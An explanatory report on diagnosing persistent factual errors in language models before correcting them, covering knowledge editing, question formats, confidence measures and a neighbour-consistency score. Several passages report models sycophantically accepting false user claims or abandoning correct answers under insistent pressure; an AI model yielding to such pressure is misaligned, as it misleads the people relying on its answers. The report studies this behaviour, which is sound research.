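# Diagnosing misconceptions in language models before correcting them

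## What counts as a misconception in a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In doing so it picks up many facts, and can then answer questions about history, medicine or mathematics without looking anything up. Some of those answers are wrong. Retraining a large model to fix one of them would be far too expensive, so since about 2020 researchers have worked on small, targeted repairs, a field called knowledge editing or model editing. How well a repair works may depend on the kind of error. Sometimes a model answers a question wrongly once and correctly the next time. A misconception is a persistent error, in which the model gives the same false answer however the question is worded and carries the error into related questions. Diagnosis means finding out whether a model has a misconception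 before trying to correct it.

Model-editing researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of Beyoncé, "latest album" and *Cowboy Carter*. A correction keeps the subject and relation and replaces o with a new object, o*.

### One wrong answer and what may lie behind it

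This report often uses an invented example in which someone asks a model who introduced the integral sign, ∫, and the model says Newton. The right answer is Leibniz. Written as a triple, the model's answer is (integral sign, introduced by, Newton), and the correction replaces Newton with Leibniz.

From the answer alone nobody can tell how the model came to it. At least four things could be going on:

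- The model never learned who introduced the sign. It has to produce some name, and Newton is the name it connects most strongly with calculus.
- It holds the fact and fails to use it. Asked to describe Leibniz's notation, it mentions the sign straight away; asked a quiz question, it says Newton.
- It mixes up the two men. In that case the error has company, and the model also credits Newton with the dx that stands beside the integral sign.
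- It has copied a popular human error. Many people think of calculus as Newton's work alone, they write accordingly, and the model learned from what they wrote.

In 2021 Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA, a question set that tests for what they called imitative falsehoods, false answers that a model gives because people often give them. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) cited that work as evidence that making models larger would not remove such errors and might add to them. That finding was about the models of 2021 and is now dated, but the mechanism still deserves attention because training a model to predict human text also rewards it for predicting human mistakes.

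A model that has mixed something up or copied an error would answer "Newton" under almost any wording of the question. A model that lacks the fact is more likely to give different names, and one that has the fact but doesn't use it should produce it in response to some other question. Telling a missing fact from an unused one requires its own methods.

### The dispute over the word "belief"

The word "belief" is contentious for language models, so this report uses a behavioural definition that both sides of the argument can apply. A model believes an answer if it stably prefers that answer to its rivals across wordings and contexts. This definition does not involve consciousness. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses the word in much the same way, for a model that behaves as if it believes something. A misconception is a false belief that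 recurs across related questions.

Hase and colleagues argued for using the word "belief" in 2021. They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had argued that we may call a raccoon's internal state a "registration" or a "data-structure", but we will still predict the animal's behaviour with the ordinary logic of belief. They added that stricter definitions tend to exclude beliefs that real people hold. They preferred "belief" to "knowledge" because, on the traditional account, knowledge has to be true and justified. That last reason is enough by itself for the study of errors, since a model could believe the false claim that Newton introduced the integral sign, but nobody can know it.

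They then measured how belief-like the answers were in models of about 100 million parameters. On zsRE, a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, two wordings of the same question got the same answer 69.5% of the time. On a second set, built from the Wikidata database, the figure was 25.8%. The models followed logical implications more reliably from premise to consequence than in reverse. A model that correctly labeled "a viper is a vertebrate" true usually also labeled "a viper has a brain" true (85.6% accuracy on such consequences). But when a model labeled a consequence false, it labeled the premise false only 16.5% of the time.

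In one of their comparisons, on zsRE, the models' answers were consistent across wordings 91.8% of the time when they were right and 61.4% when they were wrong. So a fair share of those models' errors were not beliefs in the working sense. The models were small, which makes them a poor guide to current ones. The published version, *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2023), also reports "only limited consistency between factual beliefs". Still, the gap is a good reason to check that a wrong answer is stable before calling it a misconception.

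By 2024 Hase, with a partly different group, was more doubtful. Hase and colleagues (2024) list twelve open problems with model editing, four of which concern whether language models have editable beliefs at all. A model learns from text by many authors, so it may simulate whichever author fits the context. "Newton" would then be the answer a careless schoolbook would give, and it is unclear whose belief an edit would change. Or the model may be closer to a database, which has no aim of being consistent, so its builders would be responsible for resolving contradictions. Even a model with beliefs may not have learned how to revise them, because its training data was static and nothing in training required it to absorb new information about the world. A few training steps towards "Leibniz" may therefore not amount to a change of mind. Finally, a model can express confidence in two ways. It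 can give "Leibniz" a probability of 80%, or it can write with near certainty that it is 80% sure of Leibniz, and an edit that changes one may not change the other.

They do report some contrary evidence. Fine-tuning on human preferences pushes models towards truthful and consistent answers to some extent. In some experiments, models also learned more from data that helped them predict later data, which looks a little like weighing sources.

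Hase and colleagues (2024) argue that what a rational agent should conclude from a new fact depends on what it already believed, which seems the hardest of their arguments to answer. Suppose one model believes that a single person introduced both the integral sign and the dx. When it learns that Leibniz introduced the sign, it should credit him with the dx too. A second model without that background belief has no such reason to do so. The right outcome of the same correction therefore differs between the two models, and an evaluator cannot tell which outcome to expect without examining the model's other beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing work that had examined them.

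To test edits where the right outcome is known, they generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from Wikidata, planted dependencies among them (where someone studied makes certain occupations more likely), and trained an 83-million-parameter model on the result. A Bayesian model of the same text provided the conclusions an ideal reader would draw after each edit. The edited model gave the new fact every time, but when that fact should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model got the dependent answer right only 1% of the time. They grant that a larger model might do better, but the result shows that an edit can succeed on its own question without correctly changing the answers that depend on it.

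Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a language model trained only to predict the next word could still have beliefs, because tracking the truth could be a means to that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in some domains. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. "Use" means that the model's internal representation of a statement as true or false affects the text it generates. They leave open whether any model meets the conditions.

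Newer evidence suggests that whether a single underlying belief explains a model's responses depends on the model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, where chance gives 50%. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. The tasks were judgements under uncertainty, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, so the result applies to remembered facts only by analogy.

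Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, come closer to facts, and they supply a reason for the words "across contexts" in the working definition. A model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly and yet find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible as well, which makes the Oslo belief the more fragile. Their measure of stability for a belief P is

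γ(P) = the share of other statements x, among those the model does not disbelieve, for which Pr(P | x) stays above the model's threshold for belief.

They estimated these probabilities from internal activations in 12 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Among beliefs with matched initial support, those with lower γ moved more on average under repeated challenges from a user in 83.3% of the combinations of model and domain. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found dialogues in which models gave up facts as basic as the capital of Spain, in some cases after only a few turns, though some newer models held out longer. They searched for such dialogues, so the result shows that these beliefs can break but not how often. It seems safest to treat a model's belief in a given fact as a matter of degree.

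### How the main corrections work

The remedy that takes the least work is in-context correction, which puts the right fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes versions that store corrections and retrieve the relevant one for each question. These can retrieve the wrong entry, and the retrieved fact can conflict with what the model learned in training. The model may also follow a prompted fact without adopting it. Sutradhar and Roger put a false statement in the prompt of an unmodified 8-billion-parameter model. When the model went along with the statement, it almost always named the prompt as its source.

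Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples that contain the right answer. It changes the weights, so the correction no longer depends on the prompt, but the model may overfit to the examples or lose other knowledge. Synthetic document fine-tuning is a more elaborate form, in which another model writes many documents that all assume the new fact is true, such as a lecture on Leibniz's integral sign, a museum label, or a news item about his manuscripts. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents for each fact in their comparison models. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), consistency between documents matters a good deal for whether the model adopts the fact, and realism matters much less.

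Editors such as ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) compute a weight change directly. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first traced which internal states a model needs in order to recall a fact. The trail led to feed-forward modules in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They treat the weight matrix W of one such module as a store in which a key (the subject) retrieves a value (what the model recalls about it). An edit then takes three steps:

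1. Find the key k\*. The editor runs the model on short texts that end in the subject, here "integral sign", and averages the module's internal activity at that point.
2. Find a value v\* that makes the model answer "Leibniz". The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "integral sign is a …", so that the subject remains what it was.
3. Write the pair into the weights: Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Λ is proportional to the gap between v\* and what the module returned before. Among all changes that make k\* retrieve v\*, this one disturbs the other stored pairs least.

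MEMIT extends the method to many facts at once by spreading the change over several layers, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) explains. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports that it can handle about a hundred times as many edits as other approaches. The paper also notes that a fact and its reverse, such as "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", need separate edits. Someone who corrects a model's answer to "who introduced the integral sign?" may therefore leave its answer to "what did Leibniz introduce?" unchanged.

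Four scores are common for judging the outcome, under names that vary from paper to paper.

| Score | What it measures | A test in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Success on the edited question | "Who introduced the integral sign?" should now give Leibniz |
| Generalisation | Success on rewordings | "Whose notation is ∫?" should give Leibniz too |
| Locality | Unrelated facts stay as they were | "Who wrote the *Principia*?" should still give Newton |
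| Portability | Success on inferences from the new fact | "Where was the person who introduced the integral sign born?" should give Leipzig |

The scores can differ widely. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of the 2019 model GPT-2 XL on single facts from zsRE and limited how far each weight could move, efficacy was 92.3% but success on rewordings was only 47.2%. In 2021, Hase and colleagues saw a similar gap for inferences. Their best-tuned standard method changed the target answer every time, but changed the answers that follow from that one about 72% of the time.

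### Why diagnose first, and a caution about the evidence

The four possible causes of the Newton answer call for different repairs. If the model lacks the fact, supplying it is most of the repair, because there is no settled competing belief to replace. If the model holds the fact but fails to use it, an edit repeats what the weights already contain, and a better prompt might have been enough. If the model has mixed up the two men, changing one triple still leaves the dx notation credited to Newton, so the correction should cover whatever else the model has moved from one man to the other. If the model has copied a popular error, it probably learned many related claims from the same sort of text, and a single edit leaves those in place.

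These expectations need testing, but most available tests measure something else. Hase and colleagues (2024) point out that almost all evaluations of editing measure how well a method turns a model's true answers into false ones. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that the new answer is always false in CounterFact, the test set Meng and colleagues built for ROME. A typical edit changes the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris. This is a sensible way to test an editor, because a model that now says Paris is unlikely to have learned it anywhere else. But the edit replaces a true belief that the training text supports. Changing Newton to Leibniz replaces a false belief with a true one, and results from one kind of edit may not predict results from the other.

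Researchers disagree about whether correcting a model's errors is harder than inserting falsehoods. On zsRE, Hase and colleagues found in 2021 that their editor succeeded 94.5% of the time when replacing an error with the correct answer, and 97.4% when replacing the model's answer with another from its own list of likely candidates. They concluded that earlier work had overestimated how well editing fixes models. Zhang and colleagues hold that inserting falsehoods is harder, because a model initially gives counterfactual answers a lower score. The two claims may be compatible, since a candidate from the model's own list starts out probable and an arbitrary falsehood starts out improbable. Both could reflect how probable the new answer was under the model before the edit, whether or not it was true.

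Real errors would be better evidence, but they are hard to collect. Current models err mostly on difficult questions, where reliable labels are expensive, and different models may make different errors. Hase and colleagues (2024) consider two substitutes: facts that postdate a model's training, and errors that researchers plant. Newer facts are easy to find, but a model with no information about an event differs from one that has learned an old fact incorrectly. Planted errors have a known origin, but the results may depend on how researchers planted them. A few later benchmarks use verified errors from a particular model.

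## Asking the model: reworded, repeated and neighbouring questions

One wrong answer can't establish a misconception, but a series of well-chosen questions can come close, without access to the model's internals. An investigator can change the question's form, reword it, ask it many times, measure the model's confidence and ask about related facts. Researchers call this elicitation. A badly chosen question can lead the model to an answer it wouldn't otherwise give.

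### The form of the question

An open question, such as "Who introduced the integral sign?", gives the model the fewest hints, because it has to come up with the wrong answer, "Newton", by itself. But the answers are hard to mark. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, re-read eight answers that their strict grader had rejected and found that three gave the right answer inside a full sentence. Many researchers now use other models to mark the answers. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, used the majority vote of three judge models, which matched human marking about 95% of the time.

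Multiple choice is easy to mark, and it can bring out a fact that the model recognises but doesn't produce unprompted. But the options also provide clues. Liu and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that a model can sometimes succeed by picking the least wrong option without having learned the right one. The choice of wrong options matters even more for diagnosis. If the right answer is Leibniz and the other options are Euler, Gauss and Fermat, a model with a firm misconception that the answer is Newton can't give that answer, and it may well choose Leibniz and be marked correct.

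A true-or-false question asks the model to judge a single claim, and some models tend to accept whatever a user proposes. *The Future of Facts* (2026) links this tendency to sycophancy and gives the example of a model that accepts London as the capital of France. An investigator should therefore ask about both "Newton introduced the integral sign" and "Leibniz introduced the integral sign". If the model accepts both, it probably tends to agree, and its answers reveal little about what it believes about Newton. Small words can also change the correct answer. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), recent models averaged about 94% on single-answer multiple choice and 87.5% on true-or-false, though the two formats apparently used different questions. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) reports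 that models tended to pick "true" or "false" before working out the problem, so the experimenters added an instruction to solve it first. Answering first matters less when the model only has to recall a fact.

Asking a model to explain its answer can show where an error comes from. An explanation such as "Newton invented calculus, so the notation is his" points to a likely source. But the model may have made up the explanation to fit the answer, and asking for one can also change the answer. The nearest evidence is from *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested models by putting misleading text in the prompt before questions they normally answered correctly. In one group of facts, text attributed to outside sources lowered the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 14.6%. When the model was asked to reason before answering, the drop was 33.9%. Asking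 it to reconsider after a first answer helped in nearly every setting. These prompts were designed to mislead, and results might differ with neutral ones.

How much does the form matter when the fact stays the same? Liu and colleagues rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. They counted a question as solved in one format if the model got at least two of the three wordings right. GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, solved only 12.08% of the questions in all four formats. Some of those questions are very hard, so the other 88% includes many that the model could not answer in any form. The authors therefore also compute a ratio:

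cross-format robustness = (share solved in all four formats) / (share solved in at least one).

This ratio also has a weakness, because a model that guesses randomly on true-or-false questions gets at least two out of three right half the time, and so appears to solve half of them. Training on all four formats raised the share solved in every format to 19.61% and improved the ratio by 35%. Training on more multiple-choice questions mostly improved performance on multiple choice. At least part of the inconsistency therefore comes from how the model retrieves what it learned, so a failure in one format is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

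### Wording and the rest of the conversation

The next check is to reword the question without changing its format. Dutta and colleagues counted a fact as known only if the model answered both the original question and an independent rewording correctly. Across eight small models, between 1.5% and 20.9% of 1,500 questions met this standard. The same rule works for errors, so if a model answers "Leibniz" to "Whose notation is ∫?" but "Newton" to "Who introduced the integral sign?", the error isn't a misconception.

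A simulated user then challenged the models on the facts that had passed. The user contradicted the model, confidently asserted a plausible wrong answer, insisted on it, and finally appealed to an authority. Llama 3.2 3B abandoned its correct answer on 95.8% of the facts it had passed. For Qwen 3.5, the rate fell from 89.7% at 2 billion parameters to 55.4% at 9 billion.

In a corrected follow-up, Dutta and colleagues took 46 cases in which the Llama model had adopted the false answer and asked the question again after different conversation histories. The model answered 16 correctly with the whole argument in the context, 42 with only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, and 41 in a fresh conversation. The weights were identical throughout, so anyone who had questioned the model only at the end of the argument would have mistaken a temporary effect of the conversation for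 a false belief. The matching differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically reliable, so the result cannot be assumed to hold for all models. The wording of the pressure also mattered. Twelve other scripts for a single contradiction made models give in less often than the standard script did, by 13 to 29 percentage points on average.

A model that fails to give the right answer does not necessarily believe the wrong one. In an earlier run over several models, Dutta and colleagues collected 126 answers given with the whole argument in view. The models were right in 68. In the other 58, they endorsed the false answer 20 times, refused or hedged 36 times and said something else twice.

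When diagnosing a model, it is therefore best to start a new conversation for every question, though this would be a bad rule for a working assistant. Dutta and colleagues tried a policy that re-asked a question in two fresh conversations whenever a model changed its answer, and kept the result only if the two agreed. On 200 test cases, the policy removed the last two persistent errors. On another 200, where the user's correction was genuine, the number of right answers fell from 163 to zero, because the fresh conversations left out the good evidence as well as the bad.

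A question can mislead even without a surrounding conversation. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that was asked for a total in dollars in a problem that gave no price. The model pointed out that financial information was missing when the question added that the seller was born in Ohio, but when the question added an invented price of three dollars each, the model used it without comment. "When did Newton introduce the integral sign?" poses the same risk, since a model with no belief about who introduced it may answer with a date and seem to hold the false belief that Newton did.

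### Four measures of confidence

Once the question is well worded, the investigator wants to know how strongly the model favours its answer. Four measures are common, and they can give conflicting results.

Answer probability comes straight from the model's predictions. An answer a consists of tokens t₁ to tₙ, and its probability given the question q is the product

P(a | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

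When a model answers an open question, it may divide the probability of a single answer among "Newton", "Isaac Newton" and "Sir Isaac Newton", so the probability of any one wording is too low to measure the belief. Multiple choice avoids this problem because the investigator can compare the options directly.

Agreement among samples, or self-consistency, gets around the wording problem by asking the same question N times and counting:

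self-consistency = (number of samples that give the most common answer) / N.

If 27 of 30 sampled answers are Newton in some form, self-consistency is 0.9. The result depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model gives answers other than its most likely one. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30. At a temperature of 0.7, a common choice, it will give the first answer about 77% of the time.

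Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own*, accuracy, use a related measure that needs no sampling. For a question with M options they compute

output consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H = −Σ p log p is the entropy of the probabilities that the model gives the options. It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Take a model that gives Newton 0.97 and Leibniz, Euler and Gauss 0.01 each. Its output consistency is about 0.88, although it gives the right answer a probability of just 0.01.

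The third measure asks the model to judge an answer. The investigator shows it the question with a proposed answer, often one of its own, and reads off the probability of the word "true":

P(true) = P("true" | q, a) / [P("true" | q, a) + P("false" | q, a)].

*The Future of Facts* uses such a probability to compare how well models produce facts with how well they verify them. It also points out that when most proposed answers are correct, a verifier can score well by approving all of them. If only one in ten is wrong, approving everything is right 90% of the time, so a useful verifier has to beat 90%.

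Models sometimes reject their own answers when asked to judge them. *RankAlign* (2025) calls this the generator-validator gap, and argues that a consistent model would rank all the candidate answers in the same order whether it was producing or judging them. Its training method shrank the gap by 31.8% on average. In the running example, a model that answers "Newton" but gives "Leibniz" the higher P(true) probably has the right fact but fails to use it when answering.

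Finally, the investigator can ask the model to give a number for how sure it is. This stated confidence can be collected even from commercial models whose probabilities aren't available, but it may mean very little.

### What a model's confidence tracks

Yax and colleagues tested stated confidence in ten small open-weight models. Before each multiple-choice question, they asked the model to estimate its accuracy, then compared the estimate with the probability that the model gave the right option. The two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

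Yax and colleagues then trained the models to predict their own accuracy, and the correlation on test questions rose to r = 0.73. This comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of changing the format. The first figure comes from numbers that the models wrote, while the second comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads a value from the model's internal activations, which was trained together with adjustments to the model's weights. Yax and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that an untrained probe would have been useless as a baseline because it gives arbitrary values. An experiment that trained the models' written numbers, or fitted a probe to the unchanged models, would separate the two effects.

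The more useful result for diagnosis is that trained confidence sometimes tracked a model's output consistency more closely than its accuracy. On medical questions, the trained confidence of one 9-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with its output consistency and at 0.81 with its accuracy. Its confidence was often high when it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlation was stronger with accuracy (0.99) than with output consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training data. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, so the models could learn how well they did on that sort of problem. When the models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine, their confidence went back to tracking output consistency.

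Their explanation is that a model has access only to its own beliefs. If its training text contained errors, it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one and be unable to tell them apart. This is partly speculation, since they studied only small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning. Researchers have also found hidden knowledge, which can be read from a model's activations but does not show in its answers or their probabilities.

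If Yax and colleagues are right, confidence can help to separate a belief from a guess, but it is a poor guide to whether the belief is true. An investigator who already knows the right answer can still treat high agreement on a wrong answer as evidence of a misconception, and low agreement as evidence against one. But looking for errors by asking a model where it is unsure would miss misconceptions, because the model gives those wrong answers confidently. The number of errors that count as high-confidence also varies widely with the measure of confidence.

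### From one question to several facts

All four measures concern one question at a time. A misconception should also show in answers to related questions, which Hase and colleagues' 2021 paraphrase and entailment tests examine. The paraphrase test, taken from Elazar and colleagues, measures the fraction of pairs of wordings that produce the same answer. Five wordings make ten pairs, so if four wordings give Newton and one gives Leibniz, six pairs agree and the score is 0.6. Scoring doesn't require the right answer, so the test applies to false beliefs without modification.

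In their entailment test, Hase and colleagues counted only cases in which the model was right about the premise. "Leibniz introduced the integral sign" implies "A German introduced the integral sign", but a model that rejects the first statement may consistently accept the second, because another German could have introduced the sign.

These tests measure whether a model is consistent in general, but not how firmly it holds a particular fact. Xu and colleagues tried to turn consistency into a score for a single belief.

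### Neighbor-Consistency Belief

In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues collected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples, which is perfect self-consistency. One question was which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, and the correct answer was Marcelo Viana. They then asked the same questions after a passage in which several other AI agents gave the same wrong answer, such as Jacob Palis. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

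They concluded that self-consistency misses something, and suggested that a robust belief is one that fits with the model's other knowledge. Suppose a model answers a target question correctly. It may have a structured belief, in which case it should also answer neighbouring questions correctly, or it may have memorised an isolated fact, in which case its success on the neighbours is closer to chance. By Bayes' theorem,

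odds of a structured belief = prior odds × P(all neighbours right | structured) / P(all neighbours right | isolated).

If a model with a structured belief almost always answers neighbouring questions correctly, and a model with an isolated belief can only guess, then eight correct answers to yes-or-no neighbouring questions multiply the odds that the belief is structured rather than isolated by about 2⁸, or 256. This calculation also assumes that both kinds of model do equally well on the target question and that the answers to the neighbouring questions are independent of each other.

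Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so Xu and colleagues replace them with frequencies. The Neighbor-Consistency Belief score (NCB) is

S = p̂(correct | target) × [p̂₁ × p̂₂ × … × p̂ₘ]^(1/m),

where p̂ is the share of samples with the correct answer and m is the number of neighbours. The second factor is the geometric mean of the neighbours' frequencies. Taking the m-th root keeps the score from shrinking just because a fact has many neighbours.

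If the model always answers a target correctly and the target's four neighbours are at 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, their product is 0.036 and S is its fourth root, about 0.44. With neighbours at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.583 and S ≈ 0.87. Self-consistency is 1.0 in both cases.

An ordinary average of the first set would have been 0.575, so the one weak neighbour lowers the geometric mean much more than it would lower an ordinary average. As the formula stands, a single neighbour that the model never gets right brings the whole score to zero. A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no neighbours scores about 0.5 however many there are, so the 0.44 in the example is no better than guessing. The score is useful for ranking facts but should not be read as a probability.

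To test it, Xu and colleagues assembled 2,000 facts that don't change over time, with about eight neighbouring questions for each. Some are yes-or-no questions about an attribute or consequence of the correct answer. Others are multiple-choice questions in which the model must tell the correct answer from similar entities. A model wrote the questions, other models checked them, and at least two of three human experts had to approve each one.

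They then took the facts that a model answered perfectly, ranked them by score, and compared the top and bottom 35% under two kinds of pressure. In one, another agent gave a wrong answer or talked about a wrong candidate. In the other, the misleading text came with a source, ranging from a social media post to an academic paper. The table gives the fall in accuracy, as a percentage of the starting level, after one piece of misleading context.

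| Model | Other agents: low scorers | Other agents: high scorers | Cited sources: low scorers | Cited sources: high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo2-32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

High-scoring facts kept more of their accuracy in every column, and the gap did not clearly shrink or grow across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The gap also remained with only a fifth of the neighbours. But when OLMo2 had a chance to reconsider after reading misleading sources, the bottom 5% of its facts lost less accuracy than the top 5%, though each group had only 31 facts. The figures also exclude refusals, which the reasoning model gave more often on low-scoring facts.

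Facts with high scores tend to be better known and easier. Their median popularity was about 7 on a ten-point scale, against about 4 for facts with low scores, and the main comparison does not match the groups on popularity. A popular fact and its neighbours probably appeared more often in the training text, so popularity could explain both the high score and the resistance to pressure. If so, the score might still be a useful predictor, but it would be weaker evidence about structure than Xu and colleagues suggest.

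The format of neighbouring questions can also distort the results. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a model said that a railway started in Belfast, "which is located in Waldo County, Maine". Asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, Maine, it said no. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a gap in its knowledge of geography, but the yes-or-no format could equally explain it, since the model had just stated the fact in an open answer. An investigator who finds that a model gets a neighbouring question wrong should ask it in another format before drawing conclusions.

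Giving way to other agents also doesn't necessarily mean that a belief was weak, since it can be sensible to change one's mind when several colleagues independently disagree. In a later test with six agents that all gave the wrong answer, the same Qwen3 model still got 62% of its low scorers and 81% of its high scorers right, far above the 33.8% in the pilot. Having one agent give the right answer helped noticeably. The amount of damage evidently depends on the facts and the set-up, so the difference between high and low scorers seems a safer finding than any single percentage.

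Xu and colleagues also built a training method on this idea. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B on reworded questions and answers about 100 facts it had initially got wrong. They then kept a frozen copy of the trained model as a teacher. The teacher received only the question, while the student received the same question after a passage about neighbouring facts or unrelated text. The student learned to match the teacher's answer probabilities whatever the passage contained.

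Without pressure, the new method's accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 92.4% for training on rewordings alone. Under pressure, its accuracy averaged 60.6%, compared with 30.9% for rewordings and 33.4% for training on supporting evidence. The comparison is not quite even, because the new method used 30,000 examples while the others went through 10,000 three times, and the new method also started from a model that had already learned the answers.

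Unlike most experiments on changing facts, this one corrected errors the model really made. But Xu and colleagues selected the 100 facts only because the model failed on them, so some failures may reflect misconceptions and others gaps in knowledge. They also warn that someone could use the method to entrench false information, since a model that ignores its context will ignore good corrections too.

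### Scoring a false belief

These NCB results all concern correct beliefs. As it stands, the score is nearly useless for diagnosing errors, because its first factor is the frequency of the correct answer. If the correct answer is Leibniz, a model that always answers "Newton" scores zero, and so does a model that gives a different wrong name each time.

The obvious change is to count answers that fit the false belief. For the claim that Newton introduced the integral sign, the score becomes

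S(Newton) = p̂(Newton | target) × [p̂(b₁) × … × p̂(bₘ)]^(1/m),

where bᵢ is the answer to neighbour i that would be right if Newton had introduced the sign.

Choosing the neighbours is harder than it looks. Xu and colleagues did write questions about wrong candidates, and even mention Newton and Leibniz as an example of a target and its rival, but they used these questions only to produce misleading context. The questions ask for true facts about the wrong candidate. "Was Newton English?" is no help here, since a model will say yes whatever it believes about the integral sign. The neighbours have to mention the sign and leave out Newton's name:

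- "In which country was the person who introduced the integral sign born?" (England if Newton, Germany if Leibniz)
- "Was the person who introduced the integral sign ever president of the Royal Society?" (yes if Newton, no if Leibniz)
- "Did a German introduce the integral sign?" (no if Newton, yes if Leibniz)
- "Who introduced the dx in integrals?" (Newton, if the model has mixed up the two men's notation)

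Suppose two models both answer "Newton" in 90% of samples. On the neighbouring questions, the first gives the answers that fit Newton with frequencies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 (a geometric mean of about 0.74) and scores 0.67. The second gives them with frequencies of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 (a geometric mean of about 0.16) and scores 0.14. Self-consistency on the target question is the same for both, but only the first model seems to have a misconception. The second may have the right fact and fail to use it when asked directly. Computing the same score for Leibniz would help to check this.

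The first two neighbouring questions require two steps, from the sign to a person and from that person to a birthplace or an office. A model that firmly links the sign to the person may still fail at the second step. Xu and colleagues avoided such questions in their set. The last question is a fair test only if the model also attributes both symbols to one person. A low frequency on that question might mean that the error is confined to one symbol, so an investigator would want to check each question's result as well as the total.

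This version of the score appears to be untested. A fair test would need errors that a particular model actually makes. Each false answer would need its own neighbouring questions, because a model that credits Newton with a symbol has a different false belief from one that credits Euler with it. The test would also need to compare the score with plain self-consistency, to see whether the extra questions help predict which errors persist under rewording and pressure.

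## Finding which entities and concepts a model mixes up

Related questions can show that a wrong answer is part of a larger pattern, but the investigator has to think of them first. Someone who doesn't suspect that the model confuses Newton with Leibniz has no reason to ask about the dx notation. A map of the model's errors across a whole subject would show which people, diseases or ideas it swaps, how often, and in which direction.

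### Concept inventories

Physics teachers face a similar problem with their students, and they use a multiple-choice test called the Force Concept Inventory to find out how students understand force. As Lamkin, Patel and colleagues explain in *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?* (2026), each question in a concept inventory has one right answer and several distractors, wrong options that match common conceptual mistakes. A question might ask which forces act on a ball after it leaves the thrower's hand. A student who chooses "gravity and a fading upward push" probably believes that motion needs a force to sustain it. If the same student makes the matching choice in questions about rockets and hockey pucks, the teacher has found a misconception.

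Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to models. They gave five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Llama 3.1, security tasks that ranged from recalling definitions to designing secure programs. They then labelled the errors in each answer that earned 60% of the marks or less, and refined the labels into 51 recurring misconception patterns. For example, models treated MD5, which computes a fixed-length fingerprint of data, as a form of encryption. They swapped authentication (checking who a user is) with authorisation (deciding what that user may do). They also recommended HTTPS, which protects data in transit, as a defence against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page.

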